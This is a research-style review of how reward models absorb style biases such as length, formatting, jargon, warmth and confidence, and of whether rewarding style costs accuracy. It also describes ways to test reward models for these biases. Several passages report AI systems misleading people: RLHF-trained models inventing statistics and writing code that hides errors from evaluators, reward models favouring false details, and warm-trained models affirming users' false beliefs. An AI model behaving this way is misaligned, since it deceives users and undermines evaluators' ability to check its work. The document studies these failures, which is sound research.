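Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes and always writes longer answers. Without style terms, X's score is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than Y's. If votes on the other models show that such a difference in length adds 0.30, X's lead with style control is only 0.11, which corresponds to winning 53% of the time.

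The weights show which features tend to win, but voters may not like those features for their own sake. If longer answers win partly because they explain more, the weight for length includes the value of the explanation. Style control then removes credit that the model should have received for explaining more.

In the raw votes, winning answers tend to be longer and more heavily formatted. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. Exclamation marks were also 17% more common in winners, and an affirmative tone 13% more common. But the winners were 20% longer, which gave them more room for both, so those two differences may not reflect a preference for enthusiasm.

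### Features that accompany good answers

A device can be common among winning answers even if no rater likes it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the preference dataset used to train the four reward models they tested. When only one answer was structured, for example as a list, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. A reward model fitted to these pairs using only one of these features would add 0.64 to an answer's score for structure, or 0.18 for jargon.

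Raters who are indifferent to jargon could produce that 54.4%. Suppose they care only about detail and choose the more detailed answer 70% of the time. Suppose also that when only one answer has jargon, the one with jargon is more detailed in 61% of pairs. The answer with jargon then wins 0.61 × 0.70 + 0.39 × 0.30 = 54.4% of the time.

If a reward model could measure detail perfectly, rewarding jargon would not improve its predictions here. Real reward models measure detail imperfectly, so they can predict raters' choices better by using jargon as a sign of detail. More data of the same kind may not solve the problem, since Lamparth and colleagues note that this ambiguity can persist however many pairs there are.

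In Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, a feature appears largely without the other features that usually accompany it. The average correlation between a feature and the choices made was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

When these features varied on their own, people slightly disliked them on average, but the reward model still scored answers with them higher. If the model had only copied or exaggerated people's tastes, its correlation would have the same sign as theirs. This mismatch is what one would expect if the model had learned to reward features that tend to accompany good answers instead of the qualities that make them good.

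Lists and jargon seem to have reached the reward models in different ways. The correlation between lists and people's choices was higher on the counterfactual pairs than in the training data, so people probably like the format itself. The correlation for jargon was lower on those pairs, which suggests that people had chosen answers with jargon for their other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that both shifts could also have occurred because people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

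The comparison has weaknesses. The people who judged the counterfactual pairs did not make the choices in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the training choices human, but Skywork combines several datasets, and models may have produced some of the labels. The lean towards jargon is also small, at 54.4%. If only a fifth of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, that figure would be barely distinguishable from an even split.

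A preference for agreement with the user could get into reward models the same way as a preference for jargon. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when most users' claims are valid, raters prefer agreeable answers because those answers are right, but a reward model may still learn to reward agreement in general.

### How closely do reward models follow their data?

Zhang and colleagues compared the formatting in several preference datasets with the preferences of models trained on them. To test a model, they took 200 answers with a given feature, removed the feature and checked which version the model scored higher. The table shows the results for FsfairX, a reward model trained on 700,000 pairs from public datasets.

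| Feature | Winning answers with it | Losing answers with it | FsfairX preferred the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 15.0% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

FsfairX favoured the four features that were more common in winning answers and disfavoured the two that were more common in losing ones. If its preferences were unrelated to the data, all six would match only one time in 64. The strength of the preferences is harder to interpret because a small but consistent bonus can decide nearly every comparison between otherwise identical answers.

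Another model, Zephyr, followed its data less closely. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, Zephyr's preferences match the direction of its training data for only two of the six features, although they describe the two as consistent. For example, exclamation marks were slightly rarer in winning answers, yet Zephyr preferred the version with them 72% of the time. So something other than how often a feature appears in winning answers must affect what a model learns.

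To test this more directly, Zhang and colleagues removed all examples of a given format from a dataset. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in that format, labelled the formatted answer the winner, and trained reward models on different amounts of this data.

| Biased pairs added | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
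| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is roughly 100 pairs and 0.70% is roughly 500. So few pairs can matter because only the format can explain which response won, and because no other pairs in the dataset contradict that pattern. In ordinary preference data, lists sometimes lose, and other differences can explain many of their wins. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a format bias from very little data, but biased pairs making up 0.7% of a dataset would probably have less effect if lists were already common in it.

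### What the base model contributes

The reward model trained with no biased pairs preferred bold text 57.5% of the time, although its training data contained no bold text. With 200 test pairs, this is only just distinguishable from chance. If the preference is real, it probably came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the language model that Zhang and colleagues turned into the reward model.

A reward model starts with nearly all the weights of the language model it is built on. Training on preference data then changes those weights as much as needed to predict the raters' choices. If paired answers rarely differ in some feature, the choices provide little information about it, and the reward model is likely to keep any leaning the base model had.

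Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma scored words about achievement and love differently despite identical training data, and they traced the difference to the base models. They first found the same split in ten leading reward models from various developers. They then compared the probabilities that the original language models assigned to the words. Even before either model was trained to follow instructions, Llama ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

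They also used a formula that treats the difference between two language models as a reward. In the ideal result of reinforcement learning described earlier, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward). Turning this around gives

reward = (1 / β) × ln(new probability / old probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between them. Any two language models can supply the old and new probabilities, even if neither was trained from the other. Christian and colleagues weighted the result to stop very improbable words from dominating it, then asked what reward would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" had the lowest except for a formatting symbol.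 "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

More preference data reduced the difference between the reward models. In tests with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, the Llama and Gemma versions came close together only at about 100,000. At that point, both still differed from reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, though the developer had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

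These experiments did not test jargon, warmth or hedging. Christian and colleagues suggest that preference training deals with style and tone effectively, while values are harder to change. Style varies in almost every pair of answers, so preference data may well override a base model's stylistic leanings sooner than its leanings about freedom and love. A reward model is more likely to inherit its response to stated confidence scores from the base model, because such scores hardly ever appear in preference data.

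### AI-written answers and AI labels

Before preference training, developers usually put a language model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Chatbots get much of their recognisable style from these two stages, and some of it appears before preference training begins.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how base models and post-trained versions of the same models continued the openings of human-written essays, news articles, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. The continuations were kept to similar lengths. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models', so machine authorship alone does not make text sound like a chatbot.

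Anand and colleagues then calculated the average difference between a finished model's internal activity and its base model's, and removed that component while the finished model was writing. For 8 of 11 models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. Removing a random component did not have the same effect. Because they compared only base and finished models, these results do not show which stage of training produced the style.

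In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of models, Zephyr and OLMo-2, write short stories at each stage of training. They measured how predictable each story was using a base model from the other family. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per word fragment after supervised fine-tuning than before it, and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. Preference training (DPO) left this measure almost unchanged.

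Sycophancy also appears before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

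These results weaken the case that raters are responsible for everything people dislike about chatbot prose, but raters may still be responsible for some of it. If the example answers come from an existing chatbot, earlier raters may have helped shape them. All three studies also concern how models write, which by itself is weak evidence of how a reward model scores answers.

Still, a reward model might start out giving higher scores to its base model's writing style, because developers often build reward models from language models that have already had supervised fine-tuning, as both Christian's and Zhang's teams did. Preference data can do little to correct this if both answers in nearly every pair are in that style, because the formula uses only the differences between them.

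Nik Khah and Bahreini tested part of this idea by asking the same models to judge pairs of stories, to see whether learning to write predictably also made them prefer predictable writing. No trained model's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point over its base model's, although the data could not rule out growth of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. The models did become more influenced by story length. These were small models prompted to judge fiction, so a reward model trained to score answers might behave differently.

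A model's preferences can enter preference data more directly when an AI does the labelling. When Zhang and colleagues gave their formatting pairs to GPT-4 Turbo, it preferred the version with the feature between 76% and 90% of the time for all six features, including emoji and links. A reward model trained on such choices would accurately learn another model's preferences rather than a person's. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) describes a similar difference between models and people. Language models tended to favour AI-written product descriptions, while a small group of people, who did not know which were which, generally preferred those written by humans.

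The instructions given to an LLM judge can change which preferences enter the data. GPT-4 also labelled the UltraFeedback dataset, scoring answers separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. Bold text was only slightly more common in the winning answers (3.2%) than in the losing ones (2.6%), and Zhang and colleagues suggest that format had less influence because the criteria were specific.

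Scoring criteria can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote instructions for an LLM judge that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. The model trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately with users 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised this rate and sometimes lowered it.

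### Where the four devices fit

Zhang and colleagues changed the training data and found that the reward model's preference for bold text and lists changed too. The evidence is less direct for where preferences about fluency, metaphor, human-like tone and confidence come from. The middle columns of this table show what researchers have measured, and the last column is inferred from those measurements.

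| Device | Measured in people's choices | Measured in reward models or LLM judges | Likely source of the reward model's preference (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Annotators favour more probable wording at equal correctness | LLM judges favour predictable text more than people do | Raters' tastes, perhaps strengthened by the base model |
| Metaphor | Effects on attitudes only, not on ratings of AI answers | Nothing | Unknown |
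| Human-like tone | Winning answers sound slightly less human | GPT-4 Turbo prefers exclamation marks and an affirmative tone | AI labels, where a reward model likes such a tone |
| Confident wording | Authoritative answers win slightly more often; hedges are slightly rarer in winning answers | Reward models mark hedged answers down, often heavily | Raters' tastes, plus the link between hedging and weaker answers |
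| Stated confidence score | Almost no data | Reward models prefer high scores | The base model, or generalisation from confident wording |

The preference for fluent text has the best evidence of starting with raters, because it appears in both the psychological experiments and the annotators' choices. The base model may add to it. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work in which LLM judges gave predictable text higher scores than people did, which would be odd if the judges had learned the preference only from people.

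People and models seem to have opposite preferences about human-like tone. A reward model trained on human choices might learn to score chatty answers slightly lower, partly because some of those answers in the data were unhelpful or false. If a reward model scores enthusiastic answers higher, its developers should first check any labels that came from another model.

Reward models' preference for confident wording probably has more than one source. Raters prefer authoritative answers only slightly, but some reward models penalize hedging enough to outweigh the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Hedged answers in preference data may also be less accurate or complete, in which case a reward model could treat "I'm not entirely sure" as a sign of a poor answer, much as it treats jargon as a sign of a good one. A researcher could test this by training a reward model on pairs in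 which hedged answers were right as often as direct ones and measuring how much of the penalty remained.

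## Does rewarding style cost accuracy?

Rewarding style usually slows improvement in accuracy and only sometimes makes answers less accurate than before. The effect depends on how heavily the reward weighs style, whether stylish answers tend to be right, and whether training changes that tendency.

### How much selection does a style bonus waste?

Suppose a reward model scores each answer like this:

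reward = quality + b × style

Quality means everything the developer wants, including accuracy, and b is the weight on style. Quality and style are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ.

In best-of-16 selection, the winner's reward is the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution, which is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If b is 0, selection therefore raises quality by 1.77. If b is larger, the winner is still 1.77 standard deviations above average in reward, but only part of that is quality:

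average quality of the winner = 1.77 × (1 + bρ) / √(1 + b² + 2bρ)

The top of the fraction is the covariance between quality and reward, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the reward.

| Weight on style (b) | Correlation (ρ) | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.22 |

When style counts as much as quality and is unrelated to it, the selected answer is still much better than average, but a reward for quality alone would do about as well with only six candidates. The selected answer's quality falls below average only when bρ is less than −1. This requires that the reward weigh style more than quality and that stylish answers clearly tend to be worse.

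The jargon bonus of 0.20 from the first section is far from that point. If half of all answers contain jargon, the bonus has a standard deviation of 0.10. If quality contributes a standard deviation of 1 to the same reward, b is about 0.1. With ρ = 0, the winner's quality is then 1.76 instead of 1.77, so a bias this small matters mainly when other biases add to it.

The formula also covers reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When runs with and without a style bonus drift equally far, the bonus reduces the gain in quality by the same fraction as in best-of-N selection.

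### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is that optimisation can change ρ. Suppose a language model at first cites a source mainly when it has a real one, so citations correlate with accuracy and ρ is 0.5. With b = 1, selection raises quality by 1.53. If training then rewards citations, the language model may learn to invent them. If ρ falls to −0.5, selection with the same reward model raises quality by only 0.88. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that a correlation measured on existing answers need not hold for answers a trained policy writes.

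The correlation also differs between prompts. Specific details are often a good sign in an answer about a real event, but any details about an event that never happened are false. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, on questions about plausible but made-up events. The model scored answers with subtly false details 2.52 points higher than versions without them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies a 93% chance that a rater would prefer the answer with false details. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Wang and colleagues used as a stand-in for human judgment, preferred it only 16% of the time.

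The formula also makes style look worse than it is by assuming that the reward model measures quality perfectly apart from the style bonus. If we add random error with a standard deviation of 1, a reward without the style bonus raises quality by 1.25. Adding a bonus with b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 increases this to 1.33, because style is now a clue to quality, as jargon was to detail in the previous section.

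Finally, accuracy is only one part of quality. Answers could become more useful overall while containing more errors, and the formula would show a gain.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

The closest real experiment to this calculation rewarded persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. In one condition, the model generated 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would shift the person's opinion most.

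For two Llama models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The reward had no term for accuracy, so in the small mathematical model the change in accuracy is 1.63 × ρ, where 1.63 is the figure for 12 candidates and ρ is the correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy. Even a weak negative correlation therefore lowers accuracy.

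False claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Selection also increased the number of factual claims per conversation, and across the study's conditions, conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. The errors could be a by-product of making more claims. If so, the loss of accuracy comes from rewarding persuasion through content, and rewarding metaphor or a friendly tone may not cause it.

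### Did RLHF teach models to mislead?

The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best-known evidence that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. In one of its two tasks, a language model answered a two-choice question about a story of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

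For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, since they had found that people checking code mostly wrote a few simple tests.

They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read it all. Programmers had ten minutes.

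| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the model's answers more often after training, although the answers were barely more often correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the difference. People didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the story questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

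Some changes were in content. The trained models invented statistics and chose quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. Other changes were in form, such as arguments that no longer contradicted themselves and programs that were harder to follow. Wen and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found a serious problem with the story questions. The training program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. Because the language model usually lacked the information it needed and the reward scores could not identify correct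 answers, training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the full text.

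They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so readers might still have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing. But even if approval of wrong answers had risen from 47% to 70%, as it did in the human study, readers would have accepted a wrong answer on about 20% of questions after training (0.28 × 0.70), compared with 24% before it (0.51 × 0.47), because the model gave fewer wrong answers.

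Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That defence is fair for questions too long or difficult for anyone to check, but weaker for everyday questions, where a reward model can often distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The human results are still good evidence that people approve more errors when training rewards plausibility and can't reward correctness, but they are much less informative about ordinary RLHF. In support of this reading, models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness answered more accurately, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

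*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the highest satisfaction rating, a larger share than for the original model. On one of its tests, empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common. The rise in weasel words shows that training on approval doesn't always produce assertive text.

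### Training models to be warm

Warmth is a better test of style because researchers can add it to existing replies while trying to keep the facts the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer tone. They then trained five language models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. This supervised fine-tuning involved no raters or reward model, so it tests what happens when a model becomes warmer, whatever the reason.

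On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe the warm models as about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to affirm such beliefs. In their illustration, the model tells a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

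As a cold-tone control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. Shorter replies don't explain the difference, since warmth still added 7.0 points to the error rate after the researchers adjusted for length.

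The rewriting may have changed more than warmth. The instructions to GPT-4o, printed in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to preserve every fact, but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. A model that learns to validate feelings may start to validate claims as well. If so, the extra errors come from a habit of agreement learned along with the friendly tone, and a warm style without that habit might be harmless.

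The cold control also leaves a gap, because nobody trained the five models on the original replies. Cold rewriting might have improved accuracy, hiding damage that training on these conversations would do in any style. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm versions. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points.

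| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Warmth made almost no difference in Shi and colleagues' experiments. They conclude that accuracy fell because chat conversations differ from test questions. This explanation is convincing for their own models, because training on the original replies did broad damage, lowering two models' scores on school mathematics by 14 and 27 points. It is less convincing for the earlier study, where the warm models kept their mathematics scores and cold training on the same conversations did little harm.

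These results also provide little evidence about agreement with false beliefs, because the three models had almost no room to get worse. On the sycophancy test that Shi and colleagues used, the models resisted the user's opinion only 4–6% of the time before any training.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues helps separate knowledge from honesty. They wrote 4,803 training examples that resembled the test questions, with all the answers in a warm tone. Scores for misconceptions, trivia and medicine then stayed within 3 points of the original models'. But scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally, fell by 9 to 23 points. When the tone instead depended on the topic (firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support), the MASK score rose for one model and fell by 6 to 8 points for the other two.

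Training a model to be warm can therefore leave its knowledge intact but make its answers less likely to reflect that knowledge. This fits the earlier finding that warm models did worst when a correct answer meant contradicting the user. It also means an ordinary knowledge test could miss the problem.

Shi and colleagues also tried rewarding empathy directly through reinforcement learning. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. This comes closest to testing what a reward for warmth would do, but it was a single run with one 7-billion-parameter model, and the reward also included terms for length and response quality.

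### When style and accuracy rise together

Training a model against a biased reward model does not always make its answers less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that gave higher scores to invented details. The Llama model's accuracy and stated confidence on trivia questions did not change. Accuracy fell only when they added a length penalty, which a later section discusses. Trivia questions ask about real things, so the trained model could still invent more details when asked about events that never happened.

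A persuasive style can also accompany large gains in accuracy. In the corrected version of the story experiment, the instructions called for a persuasive argument in a "scholarly yet assertive tone". The model's accuracy still rose by 23 points, because the reward model could compare the argument with the story, which made finding the right answer a good way to be convincing.

The political experiment had a similar result when Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, while persuasiveness hardly changed. Some of those conversations may have come from stronger models, in which case the Llama models could have learned to be more accurate while learning the style.

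Developers can also limit a style to the prompts where it helps. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it scored higher on trivia than under any of their other instructions. Results for Llama 8B were more mixed. Telling it to be warm in every reply halved its score on medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a longer prompt led it to reason more carefully.

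Clear writing can also make errors easier to find. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues compared two wrong solutions to the same problem. The one written before RLHF put its main check in a separate, named function, where evaluators could easily see the mistake. The one written after RLHF used nested loops and passed every test that evaluators wrote, but only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier program. Across the wrong programs, those written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic.

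In the story task, by contrast, more coherent arguments made errors harder to find. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which alerted the reader. A developer who wants raters to catch mistakes therefore has reason to reward writing that shows its steps so raters can check them, but less reason to reward an argument merely for being smooth.

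## How can a reward model be tested for rhetorical bias?

Researchers can test for a device they suspect by making counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ only in that device. They score both versions with the reward model and compare the scores with people's choices. To find devices they don't suspect, they can run an automated search of the model's scores or the preference data. The search described below relies on an LLM judge to decide which preferences are mistakes, and the judge may make the same mistakes.

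### Defining the device

A test needs a definition of the rhetorical device that is narrow enough for a rewriter to follow. "Make this friendlier" could add praise, sympathy, exclamation marks or extra advice, and a higher score from the reward model would not show which of these caused it. "Open with one short friendly phrase and change nothing else" makes the cause easier to identify. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, recommend trying an instruction, reading the rewrites it produces and adjusting the wording until they change the intended feature.

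These invented examples show what a pair might look like for three devices.

| Device | Question | With the device | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | Why do some vaccines need boosters? | Immunity from some vaccines is a battery that drains over the years, and a booster recharges it. | Immunity from some vaccines gets weaker over the years, and a booster makes it strong again. |
| Human-sounding phrase | How do I get red wine out of a carpet? | Happy to help you with that. Blot the stain with a cloth, then apply cold water. | Here is how to do that. Blot the stain with a cloth, then apply cold water. |
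| Easier sentence | Why does bread go stale? | Bread goes stale because its starch slowly hardens, even when no water escapes. | Bread's staling is attributable to gradual starch hardening, even absent any water loss. |

The version with the metaphor has 17 words and the version without it has 16, while the other two pairs have equal word counts. The friendly phrase ends in a full stop because some reward models, such as FsfairX, respond to exclamation marks.

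### Rewriting twice

Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and the model tends to change other things too. GPT-4o nearly always corrects spelling mistakes, even when the instruction is to change only one attribute. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the effect of the corrections as well as the effect of the device.

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, is the two-rewrite method from the first section, and it cancels such side effects. For an answer that lacks the device to begin with, the calculation is:

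effect of the device = r(first rewrite, with the device) − r(second rewrite, without it)

If the original already has the device, the language model removes it first and then puts it back. Averaging over many answers gives the estimate.

Suppose the vaccine answer originally read, "Immunity from some vaccines get weaker over the years, and a booster make it strong again." The first rewrite adds the battery comparison and corrects both verbs. The second removes the comparison but keeps the corrected verbs, so the two rewrites that the reward model scores have the same grammar.

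Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a problem with a known answer. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening vowel changed FsfairX's score. It should have no effect. One review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite that restored the opening vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Across the whole set, the error from comparing originals with first rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, but RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gave estimates that stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

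The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average relies on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter has the same side effects when it adds the device as when it removes it. A rewriter that lengthens a text when it adds a metaphor and shortens it when it removes one breaks this assumption, and the difference in length doesn't cancel. The second is that the reward for a side effect doesn't depend on the device. This would fail if, for example, a reward model penalised typos more heavily in technical answers than in chatty ones.

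Reber and colleagues also recommend thinking about which effect to report, because removing a device from answers that have it may change the reward by a different amount than adding it to answers that lack it. The two effects could easily differ for metaphor, since a metaphor in the original answer probably suits the subject better than one that a rewriter had to insert.

### Checking that only the device changed

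A researcher can check length by counting words, and meaning by listing the factual claims in each version and comparing the lists. The battery metaphor might fail the second check, since batteries run flat and a reader could conclude that immunity eventually disappears. The researcher would then have to choose a different metaphor or accept that the pair also tests a small change in content.

Testers should also check that the device is really there. Readers should rate how easy the two sentences about bread are to read, because word length can be a poor guide to how clear a text seems. The HumT score described earlier could confirm that the friendly phrase makes the carpet answer sound more human.

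Wang and colleagues tested their own pairs blind. They showed a language model two versions of an answer and asked it to name the difference, without telling it which feature was meant to differ. In 93% of 255 pairs, another model judged the guess to mean essentially the same as the intended feature. If the guess is "the second answer is longer", the rewriting has probably gone wrong, and someone who knows the intended device could overlook the error.

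### Comparing scores with choices

The reward model scores each version separately. People should see the two versions side by side, in random order and without labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues summarise the results with two measures:

skew rate = (1/N) × Σ I(Δsᵢ > 0)

miscalibration rate = (1/N) × Σ | I(Δsᵢ > 0) − I(hᵢ) |

N is the number of pairs, and Δsᵢ is the reward model's score for the version with the device minus its score for the version without it. hᵢ is the statement that most raters chose the version with the device. I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The skew rate is therefore how often the reward model scores the version with the device higher, and the miscalibration rate is how often the version it scores higher is not the one most raters chose.

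The same skew rate can occur with different levels of miscalibration. Suppose the reward model prefers the version with the device in eight pairs out of ten, and people prefer it in five. The model's skew rate is 80%, compared with 50% for people. If the model prefers the device in all five pairs where people do, they disagree on three pairs, and miscalibration is 30%. If people prefer the device in both pairs where the model prefers the plain version, and in three others, they disagree on seven pairs, and miscalibration is 70%.

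Miscalibration can't get close to zero when people are undecided. If raters have no preference, the majority of three votes is a coin toss, and every reward model will disagree with it about half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average miscalibration of 39.4% for their models, which probably includes some of this chance disagreement. A researcher could estimate how much by having two panels rate the same responses and counting how often their majorities differ.

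The skew rate is a count of wins, so it has the problem described in the first section. Comparing probabilities with the share of individual raters' choices is again fairer. Here are invented results for the three devices, with 800 pairs each.

| Device | Skew rate | Average probability from the reward model | Share of raters' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 71% | 55% | 54% |
| Human-sounding phrase | 66% | 57% | 47% |
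| Easier sentence | 90% | 72% | 60% |

The probabilities suggest that the reward model has copied people's preference for metaphor and exaggerated their preference for easier sentences. Its preference for the friendly phrase must have come from somewhere other than raters like these, who were indifferent to the phrase or slightly disliked it. The skew rates alone would suggest that the model exaggerates all three preferences.

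Some reward models' scores need rescaling before they can be compared with raters' choices. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that Skywork-V2-8B scored the better answer in ordinary pairs an average of 9.15 points above the worse one. The sigmoid function converts that gap into a 99.99% probability that a rater prefers the better answer, but raters rarely agree that closely. Dividing all the scores by a constant, chosen so that the probabilities match raters' choices on ordinary pairs, would put the model and the raters on the same scale.

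A reward model can agree with its raters and still be biased, so it is still useful to test what readers understand. If people who read the easier sentence about bread can explain staling better than people who read the harder one, the preference for the easier sentence is at least partly deserved.

### How many pairs does a test need?

Experiments on metaphor from 2001 to 2015 found an average correlation of 0.09 with persuasion, which corresponds to a win rate of roughly 55%. The conversion is only illustrative, because those experiments measured changes in attitude and not choices between answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

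N = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780 pairs

with one rater's choice for each. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

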